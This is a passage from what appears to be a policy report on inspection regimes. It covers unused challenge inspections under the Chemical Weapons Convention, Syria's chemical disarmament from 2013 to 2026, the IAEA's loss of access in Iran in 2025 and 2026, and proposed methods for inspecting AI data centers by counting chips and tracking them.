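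These visits suit accusers because the accuser invites the experts and can largely predict what they will find. The visits take place where the victims or the samples are, so inspectors learn little about the factory that made the poison.

The treaty also provides for a formal investigation of alleged use, in which inspectors go to the scene of an attack. They examine places the attack could have affected, such as hospitals, but normally have no access to the plant where the weapon was made. Evidence also fades over time, faster for some chemicals than for others. Chlorine disperses quickly and leaves very little behind, but a forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi planes had bombed it. According to the OPCW, no member had requested one of these formal investigations by July 2025 either. The organization has sent less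 formal missions, which it describes as ad hoc, to Syria and several other countries.

### Whether an unused right still deters

Bolton called challenge inspections "a deterrent to would-be violators" in 2002. On this view, a government considering a secret program has to consider that inspectors might come, even if they never have before. Tucker reported the same year that other officials and analysts were warning that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose all credibility unless a government used it soon. No government has used it in the 24 years since.

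The lack of requests is not an encouraging sign, because there were violations to investigate. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* reports that Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the treaty in 2013. The prospect of a challenge inspection clearly did not deter it. The right to request one may have deterred other governments, though no record would show this. It may also have led some to keep their programs smaller or easier to move.

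The threat of a challenge inspection is probably a weak deterrent. If a guilty government thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody will request an inspection, and a 30 percent chance that the inspectors would then find proof, it would put its risk of exposure at 3 percent a year. Ten percent is a high estimate for a procedure that nobody has used in almost three decades. The right to request an inspection still has some value, because a government that suspects a violation could invoke it within hours, without negotiating a new agreement.

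Any deterrent also depends on whether the OPCW could carry out an inspection at short notice. In May 2025, 13 of its inspectors trained in Slovakia with live chemical agents, using scenarios based on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. Others learned to set up a mobile laboratory, conduct interviews and negotiate with difficult hosts. By 2002 at least eight countries, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, had held trial challenge inspections, though with teams of only about ten people. These exercises are good evidence that inspectors know the procedure, but much weaker evidence about how a hostile government would behave.

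Many members have not made even the basic arrangements that the treaty requires. At the end of May 2025, when the treaty had 193 members:

- 49 had not met the requirement to offer inspectors two-year visas, or had not given the OPCW enough information to tell;
- 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry;
- 107 had not provided any information about radio frequencies for inspection teams.

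The OPCW was also still asking members for aircraft 23 years after a shortage of airline seats delayed part of the imaginary team in the Erehwon exercise. Inspectors normally have to leave after seven years, so the organization loses experience, although it has been able to rehire some of them since November 2024. Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (October 2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

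## Syria, 2013 to the present: inspections accepted under threat of force

Syria was not a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) until September 2013, so nobody could request a challenge inspection there. It joined 24 days after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, while the United States was threatening to bomb it.

### What the treaty can do about a non-member

The CWC mostly affects non-members through trade. It lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Members may not supply non-members with anything on Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas. Since April 2000 they have also had to withhold Schedule 2 chemicals, which include many ingredients of poison gas. Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, if the buyer's government certifies what the chemicals will be used for and promises not to pass them on.

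These rules do little against a government that makes the listed chemicals itself from ordinary ones. Syria's recipe for the nerve agent sarin used two chemicals that are not on the schedules: isopropanol, which pharmacies sell as rubbing alcohol, and hexamine, which campers burn as fuel.

The treaty also requires the OPCW to cooperate with the UN Secretary-General when a chemical attack is suspected in a non-member state, and to lend him staff and equipment if he asks. In 1987 the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General the task of investigating reports of chemical attacks, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement the next year. He can appoint experts on his own authority but cannot send them into a country that refuses them.

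Syria itself asked for such an investigation in March 2013, after an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Britain and France wanted the team to investigate other attacks too, and the argument over where it could go lasted until the end of July. The experts, most of them from the OPCW, reached Damascus on 18 August with permission to study three incidents. Their leader was Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had worked for UNSCOM.

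Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs a short drive from the team's hotel. They killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria agreed on 25 August to let the team in. The next day snipers hit the first car in the UN convoy, but the inspectors changed cars and went on. They found sarin in the soil and in survivors' blood, and reported on 16 September that the evidence of a sarin attack was "clear and convincing". Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

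This was quick access for a non-member, but it owed a lot to luck. The experts were already in Damascus because of a different attack, after five months of negotiations over that visit. American warships were also gathering in the Mediterranean.

### From threat to membership

On 31 August President Barack Obama said he had decided to strike Syria but would ask Congress first. Britain's parliament had already voted against taking part. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but would not do it. Russia took up the idea the same day and Syria quickly accepted it. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan in Geneva, and Syria acceded to the CWC.

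Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from both countries, to avoid air strikes. Assad told Russian television at the time that he was acting because of Russia's proposal and that American threats had not influenced him. This is hard to believe, since his government had stayed outside the treaty for twenty years and joined it within a week of Kerry's remark.

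The threat was not very credible, because Congress might well have voted against the strikes. But the assurance that Syria would be spared if it complied was better than any Saddam Hussein received after 1991. Obama plainly did not want a war, and Russia had helped write the deal and would object if Washington broke it. Although Obama had said in 2011 that Assad should go, the deal demanded only his chemical weapons. Syria's response fits Pauly's assurance dilemma, but a single case cannot show how much the assurance mattered in addition to the threat.

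The way Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention also raises a legal problem. The Security Council had not authorized the American threat, and under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty procured by an unlawful threat of force is void. A Syrian government could have argued later that Syria had never validly joined. Assad could hardly argue this after denying that the threat had influenced his decision, and the Council soon made the argument much less useful.

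### What Resolution 2118 added

On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made that timetable binding on Syria under the UN Charter. Syria could no longer escape its duties by leaving the CWC or disputing how it had joined.

The resolution gave inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site and to any person the OPCW had grounds to think important. The Executive Council's decision also let them visit any place another member named, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. On paper, these powers were much stronger than those of a challenge inspection, which involves perimeter talks and managed access.

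Enforcement was weaker. If Syria broke the terms or anyone in the country used chemical weapons, the Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII". But doing so would require a new resolution, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Western governments proposed sanctions over chemical attacks, and Russia and China vetoed them.

### Removing 1,300 tonnes in a civil war

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and some 1,230 empty munitions. The only finished agent was about 20 tonnes of mustard gas. Most of the rest was ingredients that Syrian troops would have mixed shortly before an attack, and these were less dangerous to move than finished agent.

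Inspectors arrived on 1 October 2013. By the end of that month they had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites, and fighting kept them from the other two. Syria then trucked the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. It missed most of the deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production and mixing equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
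| Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | First shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
| Ship out nearly all the rest | 5 February 2014 | 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy everything declared | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

No country would let the most dangerous chemicals be destroyed on its soil, so the US Navy neutralized about 600 tonnes aboard the *Cape Ray*, a cargo ship in the Mediterranean, and finished in August 2014. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States handled most of the rest. Syria destroyed about 120 tonnes of isopropanol at home. Inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

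This was a large achievement, and air strikes probably could not have matched it, since bombing chemical weapons stores can spread their contents. But all the figures are based on Syria's own declaration.

### A declaration that kept changing

In 2014, Syria admitted that its declaration had left out a facility for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. Inspectors then found traces of sarin and the nerve agent VX at a military research center where Syria had declared no such work. Syria also said it had turned about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used or destroyed them, but nobody could confirm this. Iraq had created the same problem by destroying weapons in secret in 1991.

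By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and 20 questions were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Syria typically admitted something after inspectors had found evidence of it, much as Saddam's government had.

Inspectors investigating attacks faced more direct danger. In May 2014 a bomb and gunfire hit an OPCW convoy on its way to a rebel-held town, and gunmen briefly detained some of the team. In April 2018 shots at a UN security team delayed the inspectors waiting to enter Douma. It was often unclear who fired, and both the rebels and the government had reasons to keep inspectors out.

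### Blame, and the loss of Syria's vote

A joint body of the UN and the OPCW attributed four attacks between 2014 and 2017 to government forces, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It blamed two others on the Islamic State group. Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in November 2017.

Syria's membership of the CWC then proved useful, because Russia has no veto in the Conference, the annual meeting of all members. In June 2018 the Conference created its own team to identify attackers. The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights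 at chemical weapons watchdog*).

The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, disclose its remaining weapons and settle the questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW, but Syria still had to admit inspectors. According to Newsday, no member had lost these rights before.

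The penalty did not make Syria more cooperative, and Al-Bab argues that it made Syria less so. Syria refused a visa to the OPCW's lead expert on the Syrian declaration, and formal talks with his team stopped for more than two years. In the summer of 2021, Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the Douma attack. Inspectors had told Syria not to move the cylinders, which they had last seen at a site about 60 kilometers from where the strike reportedly destroyed them.

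A vote in The Hague mattered little to Assad, and by then Russian air power had largely secured his government. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 had not won inspectors better access either, but the United States launched them in response to chemical attacks, so they are a poor test of whether a threat tied to inspections would have worked.

### What inspectors have reached since Assad fell

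Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors returned in March. On their first two trips they saw a dozen sites in and around the capital, including the main weapons research center, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Abdulghany writes that rotating teams have maintained a continuous presence since October 2025, though a security alert forced them out for some weeks the following spring.

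Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By then its inspectors had:

- visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples;
- interviewed former chemical weapons experts several times;
- received 37 boxes of documents, three of which held more than 7,500 pages;
- found a chemical warfare agent in barrels buried under soil;
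- concluded that at least four of the places they visited might be ones Syria should have declared.

The biggest discovery came that same month, at undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. Syria's mission to the OPCW said the searches had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, and ingredients for sarin (Security Council Report (2026)). The rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

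Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud" in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* That is very likely right, because a large army might forget a few shells but would hardly forget dozens of bombs and rockets at several sites, along with sarin ingredients, mixing equipment and hexamine. Syria may have made some of the bombs after 2013, in which case it broke the treaty by making new weapons as well as hiding old ones.

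Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself" (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Syria's new rulers fought Assad and gain from evidence against him, but OPCW inspectors took part in the searches, and the finds fit what the inspectors had suspected for a decade.

On 15 June 2026 Syria added the new sites and weapons to its declaration. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised since 2014 were still unresolved. The Conference had waived the original condition that Syria first meet all the demands made of it in 2020. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons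 in Syria since 2014, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using such weapons.

### Obstacles with a willing host

Even with the government's help, inspectors visited only a little over 20 of roughly 126 known or suspected locations in about 14 months. At that pace, the other hundred or so would take around six years. Dallafior and Syrian ministers have agreed to speed up the inspections.

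Many roads to the sites are unsafe. The OPCW (2025) cited a mine-clearance charity's count of more than 900 people killed or injured by unexploded ordnance in Syria between December 2024 and late May 2025. In July 2025 the Executive Council held a special session on Israeli attacks in Syria. Qatar, which then represented Syria at the OPCW, had requested the session because the attacks were obstructing efforts to dismantle the program, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Convenes Special Session on Israeli Attacks in Syria* (2025).

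The new government does not fully control the evidence either. In January 2026 it told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. A government that was hiding something could make the same claim, so the OPCW is still waiting for the results.

### Threat, membership and a change of government

| | Under threat of strikes, 2013–2014 | As an ordinary member, 2014–2024 | After Assad, since 2025 |
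|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 21 of 23 declared sites in a month | Declared sites and some laboratories | Declared and undeclared sites |
| People | Mostly officials presented by the government | The same, with formal talks halted from 2021 | Former weapons experts |
| Records | Few original documents | Few original documents | More than 60,000 pages, by Syria's count |
| Weapons | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals removed or destroyed | No hidden stockpile found | More than 70 munitions found, 42 destroyed |
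| Main obstacle | Fighting | The government | Mines, air strikes and lack of money |

Syria's legal duties were practically the same in all three periods. The CWC and Resolution 2118 gave inspectors a right to visit any site in both 2016 and 2026, so the law cannot explain the difference in what they saw. That depended on whether the government feared an attack, and later on whether it had anything to lose from the truth.

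The threat worked best for steps that outsiders could count, such as loading a set number of tonnes onto a ship by a certain date. It worked badly for hidden weapons, because the United States could not threaten Syria over a warehouse it did not know about. Syria could comply with every visible demand and still keep enough sarin for later attacks. Most of the pressure on Syria ended once the ships had left.

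Membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention did less than the threat of force to open sites, but it kept inspectors at work for ten years after the threat faded. The contradictions they had recorded in Syria's declaration gave them questions to ask Assad's former experts in 2025. Syria's new government also had a reason to cooperate, because it wanted to regain the rights under the Convention that were suspended in 2021.

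A change of government gave inspectors their best access, but it is a poor model for inspections elsewhere. Assad fell in a civil war, and his successors could open his archives without incriminating themselves. They also had much to gain abroad. The day before the OPCW restored Syria's vote, the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

Iraq in 2003 is a warning against using later discoveries in Syria to conclude that the earlier evidence had proved concealment. The two governments had looked much the same from outside, since inspectors in both countries had found false declarations, missing records and bombs that the government said it had disposed of without witnesses. The search after Saddam's fall found no stockpile, whereas the search after Assad's found rockets and ingredients for sarin.

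## Iran, 2025–2026: inspectors, air strikes and charges of leaking

Iran accepted inspectors by treaty as a member of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Iran's inspection agreement under the treaty, known as a safeguards agreement, has been in force since May 1974. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's uranium enrichment plants in June 2025, two days before Israel attacked the plants.

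### The Board's vote and the twelve-day war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments, found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The case against Iran came from the May edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which described undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places. The IAEA linked these to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. The Board also found that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to unknown uses, which is much weaker than finding that Iran had done so.

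Iran responded at once by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). It told the IAEA that the plant was at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman two days later.

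The United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, then brokered a ceasefire on 24 June, according to Iran International, a London-based channel critical of Iran's government. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran.

The inspectors stopped work, with Iran's agreement, when the bombing began, and the IAEA later withdrew them all for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He had the better legal argument, because a domestic law does not excuse breaking a treaty.

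### Partial access, then a second war

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran would report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them, and inspectors would visit undamaged sites after giving notice.

UN sanctions on Iran returned nineteen days later. The Security Council had lifted them after a 2015 nuclear deal, on terms that restored them automatically if a party to the deal complained and the Council did not vote to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto their return. Iran called the restored sanctions "null and void" and said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, though it stayed in the NPT (the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution demanding access.

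Iran still let some inspectors in. By mid-February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not damaged, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material. The inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites.

The IAEA issued that report on 27 February. Grossi had attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva the day before, and technical discussions were to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections stopped, and the IAEA has since reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

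The main events since then were:

- **10 June 2026:** The Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026)).
- **Mid-June:** The United States and Iran signed an interim deal to end the war. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under it, but an Iranian diplomat said they could come only after a final deal (NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*).
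- **9 September:** With fighting flaring up again, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026)). New sanctions are unlikely, because Russia and China can veto them.
- **November:** Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites.
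- **Early December:** Iran's nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its leader had not authorized talks (PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

The majority against Iran grew from 19 to 21 to 23 votes while Iran was under attack. Changes in the Board's membership may explain some of the increase, but the bombing did not make most governments on the Board more willing to excuse Iran from inspections.

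### What inspectors could see before and after

The dates of the last visits before the war come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025):

| Place | Before the first strikes | From the June 2025 strikes to 27 February 2026 | Since 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow enrichment plant | Last visit 10 June 2025 | No access | No access |
| Two enrichment plants at Natanz | Last visits 27 May and 11 June 2025 | No access | No access |
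| Uranium processing plants at Isfahan | Visits until 9 June 2025 | No access | No access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | First visit planned for 13 June 2025 | No access | No access |
| Undamaged facilities | Regular visits to those in use | 12 of 13 visited | Bushehr only |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access | No access |

Inspectors had already lost access to parts of Iran's nuclear program before the war. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran dropped its own commitments in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to a wider range of sites. Since then, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

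The IAEA knew far more about the uranium itself. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, and Grossi has said that the 60 percent stock could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, so less than 2 percent of that amount was an estimate.

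The IAEA cannot say how much of this uranium still exists or where it is. It has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that connects one check to the next. It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, so by mid-November 2026 these checks were about 16 months overdue. Before the war, Iran had stored some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance in early 2026, but the IAEA cannot tell what they were carrying. The agency also does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan enrichment plant.

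### Why Iran might keep inspectors out of bombed plants

Iran says the danger of attack makes inspections of the bombed sites "materially impossible". The four Western governments that sponsored the September 2026 resolution reject this. They reply that, according to Grossi, there is no technical obstacle and inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

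Safety cannot explain all of Iran's refusals. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, so inspectors would not have to enter a bombed site, but Iran did not arrange it. Iran had also stopped providing written reports on the bombed plants, even though reports require no visit.

A stronger explanation is that an honest inspection would reveal to Iran's enemies what their bombs had missed. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted that no independent assessment of the damage existed, because inspectors could not get in. If they found 300 kilograms of uranium in a particular tunnel, they would have to report it to the IAEA's Board, on which the United States sits, and American planners would know where to strike next. This is an unusually severe case of the conflict between transparency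 and security that Coe and Vaynman modeled. A government planning to build a bomb would also want to hide the uranium, so Iran's refusal is poor evidence of what it intends.

The assurance dilemma applies too. Iran allowed inspectors into nearly all its undamaged sites and negotiated with the United States, but came under attack two days after a round of talks. Iran had not fully complied, since it kept inspectors out of the sites that mattered most. Still, the attack gave Iranian officials good reason to doubt that opening those sites would protect Iran.

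### The charge that inspectors spied

Iranian officials have made three charges against the IAEA, each of which needs different evidence. The most serious is that its inspectors worked for foreign intelligence services. In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, said searches had found microchips in inspectors' shoes, as Iran International reported. An adviser to the parliament's speaker said Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli agent.

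Little evidence has appeared for any of these charges. In June 2025 Iran published documents that it said proved collusion between Israel and the IAEA. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, the documents included emails from a former Israeli envoy to the agency about speakers for a panel discussion. The Jerusalem Post found that some of the other documents were public records of Grossi's visits. Both outlets are Israeli and hardly neutral, but emails about a panel discussion would be weak evidence of collusion regardless of who reported them.

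Iran's intelligence minister later weakened the charge. He presented files that he said contained private photographs of Grossi and his family, and accused Israel of spying on the IAEA (Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). If Israel did spy on the agency, information could leak from it without any inspector's help. Israel would also have had less need to spy on Grossi if he were already cooperating, though this does not prove him innocent.

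The best-documented incident concerns Fordow. After an inspection there on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's room at the site. The September edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this an oversight and gives the agency's reply:

- the pages described part of the plant's interior;
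- they contained nothing that compromised its security;
- the IAEA returned them on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the mistake;
- the incident involved no breach of confidentiality, so Iran was wrong to bar the two inspectors.

The United States bombed Fordow 27 days after the pages were returned. No public evidence shows that any government saw them, although the timing looks bad. Outsiders would need to read the pages to judge the IAEA's assurance, so it is hard for them to check.

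The Jerusalem Post reported that Grossi did not directly answer *Kayhan*'s accusation at the time, but said his priority was getting inspectors back into Iran. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, the agency itself had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iraqi agents had sought the same advantage when they bugged UNSCOM's rooms.

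American officials confirmed that their government had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop, but nobody has confirmed anything comparable in Iran. That is only partly reassuring, because the disclosures about UNSCOM came years after the eavesdropping began, and its chairmen said they had not known about part of it.

### The charge that findings helped the attackers

The law Iran's parliament passed in June 2025 was based partly on the claim that IAEA intelligence had helped Israel and the United States carry out the attacks. This could be true even if every inspector was honest, because the agency reported to member governments which plants were running, how highly they had enriched uranium and how much uranium Iran had. That information would have been useful to anyone deciding which buildings to bomb.

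However, the attackers clearly had other sources. They hit centrifuge workshops that inspectors had not been allowed to enter for more than four years, and Israel targeted senior commanders and nuclear officials, whose movements the IAEA does not track. Iran also says bombs hit the new plant at Isfahan. If so, the attackers did not get its exact location from the IAEA, which still does not have it.

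The reports therefore probably helped governments decide which plants mattered, but helped much less with aiming. Arkin's evidence about Iraq was stronger, because he traced the pilots' target folders back to UNSCOM's. Nobody has published similar evidence about Iran.

Iran still worries about leaks. In November 2026 it complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and stressed the need for confidentiality, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Such a reward could tempt an Iranian engineer as easily as an inspector.

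### The charge of political cover

Iran's third charge is that the IAEA gave its attackers an excuse. The Board voted on 12 June 2025 and Israel attacked the next day. In Iraq, the bombing of December 1998 began the day after Butler reported that the government had not cooperated fully.

The vote cannot have caused the attack, because an air campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare. Rumors of an Israeli strike were already circulating when the Board met. But Israel may have timed its attack to follow the vote, and the formal finding against Iran made the attack easier to justify, which Iran can reasonably complain about. Although the finding was mainly about old sites and poor cooperation, it was easy to present as proof that Iran was about to build a bomb.

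This does not show that the IAEA wanted the attack. Its inspectors were still in Iran when the attack began and had a visit planned for that day, which suggests that nobody had warned them. Butler, by contrast, had withdrawn his staff from Iraq on American advice. Grossi told the Board on the day of the attack that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. The member governments had voted, not the inspectors. An inspectorate could avoid giving anyone an excuse for war only by not reporting violations, which would make its clean reports worthless.

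In September 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, made a different version of the charge. He said Iran's enemies had attacked its plants, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a "pretext" for a resolution against it. The attacks did interrupt inspections, but the Board reported Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, a dispute that began years before the war. The UK government (2026) pointed out that the Board had also put off reporting Iran several times to give it a chance to cooperate.

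### How Iran differs from Iraq

UNSCOM entered Iraq under an order from the Security Council and had the right to go anywhere. The IAEA's basic right to inspect in Iran comes from an agreement that Iran accepted freely and mostly covers declared nuclear material. Even if Iran fully obeyed that agreement, inspectors would need the Additional Protocol to look properly for secret sites. The restored Council resolutions order Iran to stop enriching uranium and to give the IAEA the access it needs to confirm this, but Iran denies that the resolutions are in force.

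The attacks on Iran also had a weaker legal basis than the bombing of Iraq. The United States and Britain could point to Council resolutions that found Iraq in breach of its ceasefire terms, although other members disputed this reading. The Council did not authorize the attacks on Iran in 2025 or 2026, so Israel and the United States have to rely on the disputed right of self-defense against an expected attack. The Board did not report Iran to the Council over its violations until 15 months after the first strikes.

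In 1981 the UN Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iran cited that decision in September 2025 when it proposed a resolution at the IAEA against attacks on nuclear sites. The Council is unlikely to condemn the recent attacks, because the United States took part in them and has a veto.

Finally, Iraq could not end its duties by leaving a treaty, but Iran can withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iran's safeguards agreement would then lapse, leaving the disputed Council resolutions as the main legal basis for inspections. In November 2026 Iran was still telling the IAEA that it would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed.

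## What an inspection of a data center could check and reveal

Before the war, IAEA inspectors could account for nearly all of Iran's most highly enriched uranium because they could weigh it and seal the containers. The main product of an AI data center is a computer file, which cannot be weighed and can exist in several countries at once. No treaty yet provides for inspecting data centers, so designs for such inspections exist only on paper, but it is fairly clear what inspectors would and would not learn.

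### Chips, cables and computations

A large AI data center is a warehouse full of computer racks. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells a rack of 72 chips that work together as one machine, so a site with 100,000 of these chips needs about 1,400 racks. Fast cables and switches join the racks, and other lines connect the building to the internet. Most of the remaining equipment handles storage, power and cooling.

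Companies use the chips for two jobs. Training creates an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Most AI chips can do both, which is awkward for an agreement that bans large training runs but allows inference. To check such a rule, an inspector would have to ask three questions:

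| Question | What a visit can show | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | The number and type in that building on that day | Sales records, to estimate how many are elsewhere |
| How are they connected? | Cables, switches and lines to the outside | Seals or cameras, to show that nobody has rewired them since |
| What have they computed? | Almost nothing | Continuous records that the host cannot alter, and a way to check them |

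Counting chips needs no new technology. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors compare each chip's identifier with a declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes modeling the inventory on the itemized lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA, but rates this idea low in feasibility for now because no central body has the power to demand such lists.

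Inspectors could not open every rack on every visit, so they would have to sample. Suppose a host has tampered with 14 of its 1,389 racks, and those 14 hold about 1,000 chips. If inspectors open 100 racks at random and always recognize tampering, the chance that they miss all 14 is about (1 − 100/1,389)¹⁴, or 35 percent, so they would catch the host about two times in three.

Counting the chips in one data center doesn't reveal how many are in other buildings. However, very few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales records could show how many a country has bought, much as suppliers' records exposed Iraq's missing growth media. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, that the more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer a government can be using in secret. Smuggling or a secret chip factory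 would weaken this reasoning.

Some ways of tracking chips do not require repeated visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, which are intrusive mainly during setup. It also describes timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server, which gives the maximum distance between the two. The timing method is new, whereas governments already use on-site inspections to enforce export controls.

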